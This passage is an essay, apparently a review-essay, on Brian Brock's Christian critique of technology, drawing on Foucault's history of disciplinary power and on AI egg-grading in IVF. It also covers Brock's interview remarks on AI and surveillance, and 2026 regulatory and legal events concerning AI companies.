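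Brock answered that the modern division of labour has taken all initiative from most workers. He objected to "Taylorization", the reorganisation of work into an "idiot proof" assembly line, and pointed to how different the lives of people who make iPads are from the lives of people who buy them. He said that designers and manufacturers know ways to give workers more say, but companies dismiss most of these as financially inefficient. Brock wants Christians to consider whether some of these inefficiencies are ways of loving a neighbour.

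Companies do not always face that choice. Toyota let assembly workers stop the line when they saw a fault, and rivals copied the idea because it saved money. But the example is weaker evidence against Brock than it may seem, because an employer who allows initiative only to save money will withdraw it once the savings end.

Brock also thinks that no employer can remove initiative completely, and that "micro-resistance", a term from Foucault, starts with the initiative workers still have. If people govern themselves by rules they have absorbed, then politics has to include learning to think, speak and use their bodies differently, as well as voting. Brock suggests, for example, that bank employees could reject the bonus culture or start small-loan schemes inside large banks. He also supports more radical experiments, including the Occupy protests and the New Monasticism, a movement of American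 Protestants who try to recover monastic stability and poverty. He gives no evidence about how much any of these achieved.

### What the historians found

Foucault's evidence drew criticism almost at once. In 1977 Jacques Léonard, a historian of medicine, complained that Foucault had galloped through three centuries "like a barbarian horseman" and had greatly exaggerated how orderly French society was before 1850. Léonard also charged that Foucault had treated plans as if they were actual practice. Domínguez González and Sánchez-Pinilla Domínguez (2025), in *De la historia de la prisión a la teoría de la razón*, compare the charge with later research and find that it mostly holds.

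Very few French prisons followed Bentham's circular plan. Many of the large central prisons occupied old religious buildings or former workhouses for beggars. Single cells, the closest common equivalent to the Panopticon, were scarce. France had 4,840 of them in 1853, including 1,200 in one Paris prison, Mazas. That year, with about 51,000 people locked up after the upheavals of 1848, the government gave up on expanding their use. Politicians had objected mainly to the cost. In 1869 the local prisons had 7,570 cells for 22,343 prisoners, and an official report of 1873 found that staff put two or three people in a cell when numbers rose. Psychiatry also reached the prisons slowly, whatever its influence in the courts. In 1869 only 400 men and 41 women were in sections where prisoners were sorted based on a study of their individual histories.

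Foucault met his critics in Paris on 20 May 1978. Feldman (2021), in *The Real Effects of Rationality*, identifies two replies. Foucault said that he had set out to explain a new way of reasoning about punishment, and had never claimed that anyone had made the Panopticon a reality. He also said that a way of reasoning can have effects even when the plans attached to it fail. For example, a government that never builds its ideal prison may still train its inspectors to look for the features it would have had.

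The replies are less useful to Brock than to Foucault. Brock turned to Foucault for evidence of what people do, and a blueprint that nobody followed is only another record of what somebody thought. He has better evidence outside the prison, since most of his readers have sat in rows, answered to a bell and received marks, and know from experience that these habits spread.

Some scholars now doubt that the prison was new. In *An Updated Reading (2025) of Michel Foucault's Discipline and Punish (1975)*, Harcourt (2025) quotes the New Yorker writer Adam Gopnik, who reports their view that incarceration may be part of every complex, hierarchical society. Harcourt answers that Foucault meant to write a genealogy of disciplinary power, not a history of the prison, although the book's subtitle is *The Birth of the Prison*. Brock can accept either view, because he needs only the training of ordinary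 people to be distinctively modern, which could be true even if prisons are ancient.

The complaint that Léonard thought most serious is harder for Brock to avoid. Foucault wrote of tactics and strategies without saying who devised them, and Léonard asked what a strategy is without generals. Prison reformers disagreed with each other. Alexis de Tocqueville wanted isolation as an exemplary punishment, while Charles Lucas opposed keeping prisoners in separate cells. Brock makes the same mistake as Foucault when he writes that technology "seeks frantically to accrue as much control as possible" (p. 232). It is managers, ministers and engineers who seek control, often against each other, and anyone who wants to change a practice has to know which of them to persuade.

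Scholars have also come to use the word "Panopticon" too loosely. The New Atlantis review notes that they have applied it to parents who text their adult children and even to walkable neighbourhoods. In this sense it means little more than social pressure, which every society has had.

### What a genealogy can prove

Even if Foucault's history were entirely accurate, the habit of ranking and examining people might still be a good one. The belief that nobody should suffer as Damiens did also has a history, and Europeans lived without it for centuries, but that is no reason to give it up. A genealogy is useful against someone who defends a practice by saying that there is no other way to live. But if someone defends school examinations as fairer than choosing officials by family connection, the critic has to argue about fairness, which a genealogy doesn't address.

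Brock does not rely on Foucault for his moral argument, and finds Foucault's views "overdetermined by his Enlightenment dialogue partners" (p. 130). He seems to mean that Foucault spent so long contesting the Enlightenment's promises of reason and freedom that its terms still limited his thought. Steven Mintz makes a related criticism in the subtitle of *Foucault at 100*, that Foucault taught people to see power everywhere but made it harder to see what lies beyond it. Someone who regards every relationship as an exercise of power will struggle to say what a good relationship would be like. Brock's answer, reconciliation with God and neighbour, comes from theology.

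### Bennett's question

Bennett ends her review by questioning this answer. If the technological age has formed people so deeply that they cannot get outside it, she asks, why should anyone expect old Christian habits to change them? Foucault's history makes her question harder to answer, because the timetable itself came from monasteries, and the factory bell descends from the bell that called monks to prayer.

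Brock replies that he does not put his hope in habits. According to the Theopolis Institute review, he thinks deliberate habit-building is too close to the technological outlook and leaves people without a way to judge the habits they build. He therefore refuses to treat worship as a technique for producing better Christians. In worship, people listen to what comes from outside them. "God must create in us the ability to perceive more", he writes (p. 177).

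This is consistent, and it answers Bennett if God speaks. But people hear God's word through translators, preachers and congregations who belong to the same age as everyone else, and Brock himself says that church members have in many areas not yet overcome the patterns of the world around them (p. 241). He still has to explain how they can tell a correction from God from an opinion of their own time. A non-religious reader has to accept much more, none of which Foucault's history supports: that God exists, that God addresses people through Scripture and worship, and that they can recognise when this happens.

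Such a reader could accept a smaller claim, that people often need someone else to show them what their habits have hidden. For example, in the interview *Technology, Precursors, Resistance*, Brock says that his son Adam, who was then six and did not speak, "exposes our technological habits for what they in fact are". Life with Adam showed him how badly the modern world welcomes people who are not efficient or productive. Brock understands this theologically, but a parent with no religion could learn the same thing from the same experience.

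## The argument from particular technologies: egg testing and AI

Life with Adam taught Brock about people already living, while the case that closes Part I concerns children whose conception a clinic could prevent. Brock imagines a machine that tests human eggs and uses the example to look for technological thinking in a single device.

### A machine for testing eggs

Andrew Cameron, in *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, calls the egg-testing case a thought experiment, and Sheridan describes it most fully. During IVF, a sensor would find genetic defects in a woman's eggs before fertilisation. Clinics usually test embryos and discard those that fail, so testing eggs would mean fewer embryos die. Sheridan says the sensor looks unproblematic on the surface, perhaps even a moral boon. People who believe an embryo is a human being have the most reason to welcome it.

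Part of this was already possible when Brock wrote. Since 1990 doctors had been able to test the polar body, a small cell that an egg sheds as it matures, and infer which chromosomes the egg had kept. Brock's sensor would make such testing routine.

A standard evaluation would cover how often the sensor errs, whether it damages eggs, what it costs and who can get it. These are good questions. A woman with only six eggs, for example, would want to know how many flagged eggs are likely to be healthy. If 20 of every 1,000 eggs had a certain condition, and the sensor detected 90 percent of those but also wrongly flagged 5 percent of the healthy eggs, it would flag 67 eggs, of which 49 would be healthy.

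But the calculation starts after someone has decided that the condition is worth screening out. Cameron reports Brock's view that the machine is based on the presumption that some lives cannot be worth living, which its designers turn into technical criteria (p. 367). Sheridan adds that Brock also sees a view of motherhood in it. IVF treats infertility as a woman's illness, and the sensor is then offered as a way to "cure" her of bearing a child with a genetic defect. This adds a second problem to the one she brought to the clinic, which is what Foucault meant by problematization.

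The point about motherhood is only partly right. Doctors have long treated male infertility as well, and in the early 1990s they began injecting a single sperm into an egg, mainly to help men with few working sperm. Still, the woman takes the hormones and undergoes the surgery even when the man has the medical problem.

The charge about lives not worth living is also too strong. Most embryos with the wrong number of chromosomes miscarry, so a woman may pass over an egg simply because she cannot face another miscarriage. Many women take folic acid to prevent spina bifida, and nobody supposes they think people with spina bifida should not exist. Brock could reply that folic acid helps the child a woman is going to have, whereas using the sensor replaces one possible child with another. He could add that someone has to decide whether the sensor should test for Down syndrome as well as for conditions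 that kill within days. A clinic that buys the machine accepts that decision, usually without discussing it. This is his best point, and it holds whatever the couples' motives.

Kandlbinder (2024), in *A critical view on using "life not worth living" in the bioethics*, reaches a related conclusion without theology. Some bioethicists argue that parents have a duty to test embryos, or to edit their genes, in order to prevent lives not worth living. Kandlbinder answers that the concept of a "life not worth living" is mostly too unreliable at the beginning of life to support such a duty. This is a good reply to a doctor who tells a couple they must test, but a couple who merely prefer to test can accept it and still do so.

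### The machines that clinics have now

Clinics can now use AI to grade eggs. In *Revisiting common female infertility factors traditionally associated with impaired oocyte quality*, del Collado, Braga and colleagues (2026) studied one such system, Magenta, using the records of one IVF centre. Magenta scores a mature egg from 0 to 10, based on a photograph of the egg, the woman's age and the number of mature eggs collected. A higher score means the egg is more likely to become a blastocyst, the stage an embryo reaches after five or six days.

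The team looked back at 14,420 eggs from 1,856 treatment cycles between 2020 and 2025, of which 6,653 became blastocysts. Given one egg that became a blastocyst and one that did not, a model that used only clinical facts, such as age and weight, ranked the first higher 57.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the Magenta score raised this to 66.0 percent. The team, which included staff of Magenta's developer, called the gain modest and recommended the score only as an addition to other evidence. *Oocyte quality in the era of AI* (Gardner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the viability of an egg as elusive.

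Magenta does not test eggs for disability. If an egg could never have become an embryo, no child could have come from it, so a clinic that passes over it makes no judgment about anyone's life. To that extent, Brock's worry does not apply.

It also applies to a newer model from the same company. In *Advancement of a novel image-analysis artificial intelligence (AI) model*, Fjeldstad, Mercuri and colleagues trained the model to predict which eggs will become embryos with the normal number of chromosomes. They used 15,849 images from clinics in Canada, the United States and Spain, keeping 3,484 for the final test. The model scored 71 percent on the same ranking measure. Of the eggs in its highest-rated quarter, 66 percent became chromosomally normal embryos, against 18 percent in the lowest quarter. A clinic that threw away the lowest quarter would have lost 156 eggs that became normal embryos.

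Most cases of Down syndrome begin with a chromosome error in the egg, so this model comes close to the machine Brock imagined. But it is cruder, because its developers put eggs that never became blastocysts in the same class as eggs whose blastocysts had an abnormal number of chromosomes. Those abnormalities can include Down syndrome, which people live with for decades, and errors that no child survives. A couple can't learn from the model's result which of these outcomes they are avoiding.

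Brock's argument applies best to tests on embryos, which clinics already use widely. The Ethics and Public Policy Center's *Preimplantation Genetic Testing and In Vitro Gametogenesis* (2025), which is critical of the practice, warns that it could lead to discriminatory eugenics. In the study by del Collado and colleagues, doctors planned chromosome tests on embryos in 76.8 percent of cycles in the comparison group, women with no recorded ovarian cause of infertility. The selection Brock feared has therefore arrived without the supposed moral advantage of his sensor, which was that it would spare embryos.

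Egg scores have other uses he did not discuss. In *Are women cryopreserving enough oocytes for fertility preservation?*, Braga, Setti and colleagues (2026) used Magenta to estimate how many eggs a woman should freeze for a 90 percent chance of at least three chromosomally normal embryos. Their model based the chance of normal chromosomes on age alone. A woman under 30 with high-scoring eggs would need 9, and a woman over 40 with low-scoring eggs would need 121. Women over 40 typically froze 4 in a cycle. Of the 1,100 women whose records the team examined, 132 had returned to use their eggs.

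Frozen eggs with a numerical target are a very literal example of a standing reserve. But the figures also protect women. A 42-year-old who hears that one cycle will probably not be enough can decline to pay for it, whereas a clinic that had not done the calculation might have let her hope that one would be enough.

The use of AI to allocate donor eggs is similarly mixed. Nicholson (2026), in *AI in Embryology*, reports on a program that uses AI scores to balance the batches of eggs that go to different patients, instead of picking a single best egg. In a comparison with simulated random allocation, covering more than 18,000 eggs from 11 centres, the program cut the risk that a whole batch would fail by up to 66.1 percent. The staff are managing eggs as stock, but they are doing it so that fewer patients have a whole batch fail.

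### Why Brock offers no method

John Dyer notes that Brock draws no boundaries that would settle the question "How far is too far?" Dyer also complains that Brock offers no method, which matters most to people like a couple in a clinic, who might reasonably ask what they should do. Bennett makes much the same complaint about Brock's treatment of blogging and industrial farming. Sheridan thinks Brock never fully reconnects his conclusion, which is about the local church, with egg testing. Dyer, by contrast, finds that Brock does return to IVF in Part II, where theology changes the questions people might ask. Both reviewers can be right, since a couple may come away with better questions and still not know what to do.

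Brock deliberately offers no method. He thinks the problem of technology lies in "its addiction to methods of thinking and perceiving" (p. 168), and he even avoids the word "principles" because it suggests that ethics consists of applying them (p. 343). A couple with a checklist could reach a decision from the condition, the odds and the cost without attending to anybody. Brock wants people to become sensitive enough to notice when they should intervene at all (p. 176).

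The Theopolis Institute review does find a test in the book: whether a technology can be an act of love for real neighbours. This test is hard to apply to the sensor. The neighbours include a woman who dreads another miscarriage and adults with Down syndrome who can see that clinics are screening for people like them, and the test gives the couple no way to decide whose claim comes first.

Brock is right that a method can replace attention, but some methods direct it. For example, a clinic could require every couple to meet a family that lives with the condition before they decide. This fixed procedure would bring them face to face with an actual neighbour.

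Brock later proposed a procedure of his own in his AI and Faith interview. Members of a congregation would go away together for a week without their smartphones, then live normally for a week without them and see what goes wrong. He called this "a diagnostic act". He carries no smartphone himself, and said he could no longer get through the airports at Amsterdam and Paris. The exercise is a good one, but it is also a method, which anyone could repeat with AI.

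### Brock on the coming of AI

That interview is mostly about AI and is undated, but it is probably from 2022. AI and Faith's *Brian Brock* records that Brock became an adviser to the organisation in December 2021, and in the interview he wonders whether Vladimir Putin's power is starting to collapse. The interviewers mention the 2010 book but Brock does not, so the comparisons with it are not his.

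His interviewers report that he has no ethical objection to AI as long as people pursue the right goals with it. When they asked whether he was ready to become a cyborg, he said "I already am one", and gave antibiotics and spell-check as evidence. He would accept changes to his body that help him give life to others, but not changes meant to escape death. He said people should keep asking "To what end?" Heidegger would have found this too easy, since it still treats technology as a means.

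Brock was harsher about predictions, calling the claim that AI is coming "as speculative as the claim that the Kingdom of Heaven is coming". This has held up poorly as a forecast. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Brock meant that people who announce the future are asking for faith, and that they slip this faith into political advice. He was not calling AI a fantasy, since he believes in the Kingdom of Heaven. He also complained that the "AI-is-coming-no-matter-what" story lets people skip over the years before it arrives. Brock grew up across the fence from a huge refinery in Houston, and wanted to ask what people near such places were already giving up. The arrival of AI does not answer that question. It also does not prove that AI had to take the form it did, because companies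 and governments chose what to build and pay for.

Brock also said that modern people can only see newness as good, and he called it "our moral norm." He reached this view while asking why health care costs keep rising. It resembles Grant's claim that progress has become its own purpose, and it has the same weakness. Drug regulators treat newness as a reason for suspicion and make companies run trials before they can sell a new medicine. Brock has a better case in consumer electronics, where companies can sell people a replacement for a phone that still works.

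His next worry was surveillance capitalism, Shoshana Zuboff's term for the business of recording people's behaviour to predict and influence it. Brock compared information to oil and Mark Zuckerberg to John D. Rockefeller, and feared that AI would help move political power from governments to companies. People would then respond to "nudges and invisible incentives" instead of open argument. This differs from Foucault's discipline because someone who receives a nudge may never find out, whereas an inmate of the Panopticon could at least see the tower.

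AI companies now also sell subscriptions, so they can earn money without predicting their users' behaviour for advertisers. But subscribers still leave long records of private questions on company computers, and Brock would want to know who can use them.

### Workers, disabled people and rivals

Brock thought that Amazon's treatment of slow warehouse workers pointed towards an economy in which forced neural implants were "almost inevitable". A company might want its workers to scan bar codes through their eyes, and they would be unable to refuse. This is his least convincing prediction. A scanner worn on the hand does the same job without surgery. Some legislatures have also acted in advance, as Wisconsin did when it banned forced microchip implants in 2006. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with Brock's advice to distrust stories about an unstoppable future.

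Brock was more persuasive about who loses out from efficiency. His son Adam, by then 18, could not type in passcodes, recite PINs or attend school online. "Who's being disenfranchised", Brock said, is a basic question to ask of any technology. A technology assessor could ask it too, and could count the people a new banking app shuts out.

Brock accused Silicon Valley of helping disabled people only to win support for controversial products such as brain implants. He argued that the public dislikes the idea of drilling into people's heads but accepts it for those whose lives it already pities. He returned to the subject in a 2023 book chapter, *The Lame to Walk and the Deaf to Hear*, about how companies that live off personal data profit from exploiting disabled people. The title echoes the Gospel passage in which Jesus lists his healings as signs of who he is.

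An article in the journal Enculturation on *technocapitalist disability rhetoric* analyses two Microsoft advertisements from the 2014 and 2015 Super Bowls and argues that technology companies use disabled people for their own ends. This supports the claim about publicity, but not Brock's "only". Researchers were putting electrodes into the brains of paralysed volunteers by 2004, long before the current fashion for implants, and a person who can type again has gained something whatever the company wanted. Brock could drop the claim about motives and ask what happens to these patients when the publicity ends and the company stops maintaining the device.

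His interviewers then raised the case of China, where an authoritarian government might care less about civil liberties and so get ahead in AI and neural implants. Brock recognised the argument from the nuclear arms race, and asked whether a country could ever say "We're just not going to do that." He thinks that people who put their faith in power have to keep building it up until it collapses.

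South Africa's government did say it. It dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, when the war on its borders was ending and its leaders felt safer. This shows that a country can refuse, but also that refusing is easier without a frightening rival. Brock's answer to the fear itself is religious hope, and a defence minister who does not share that hope cannot base a plan on it.

His recent comments return to Genesis. You Tube Theology's *Smart Phones, AI, and Rejecting Our Creatureliness* (May 2026) is a clip from a podcast about his theological ethic, *Joining Creation's Praise* (2025). According to its description, he discusses AI, screens and transhumanism as part of a modern wish to avoid risk, dependence and bodily life. He argues that human beings were made for relationships, material things, Sabbath and life with God. This is close to the aim of the 2010 book, which Brock wanted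 to help people relate to creation "as creatures and not aspiring gods" (p. 26, quoted by Dyer). However, the argument is too general to explain why people use AI. A student who has a chatbot write to a grieving friend may be avoiding something difficult, but a blind man who has one read his post aloud is taking part in the life around him.

### Restraint in 2026

Grant held that when people deliberate about technology they "almost inevitably" decide for more of it. Two events of 2026 count against him. In December the European Commission announced, in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, that a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people had taken effect. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. European legislators banned these apps even though they work and people want them, which is hard to explain if modern politics can object to a machine only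 when it fails or is unsafe to operate.

The other event involved the AI companies. In September, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* on leaders who had publicly supported slowing AI development. In 2010 Brock called it ludicrous to demand a freeze on technological development. Some of the people with the most to gain from speed now speak in favour of a slowdown, though that is less than a freeze.

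Grant's defenders can reply that the European ban removes one use of image generators and leaves the generators in place. The same package of amendments postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review explained in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They can also reply that talk of a slowdown means little until a company delays a product.

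The lawsuit may be the best evidence on Grant's side. In it, chatbot subscribers allege that the leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could hold safety talks. Competition law lets customers sue companies for conspiring to offer them less, but people who think the companies are offering too much, too soon, have no equally familiar claim.
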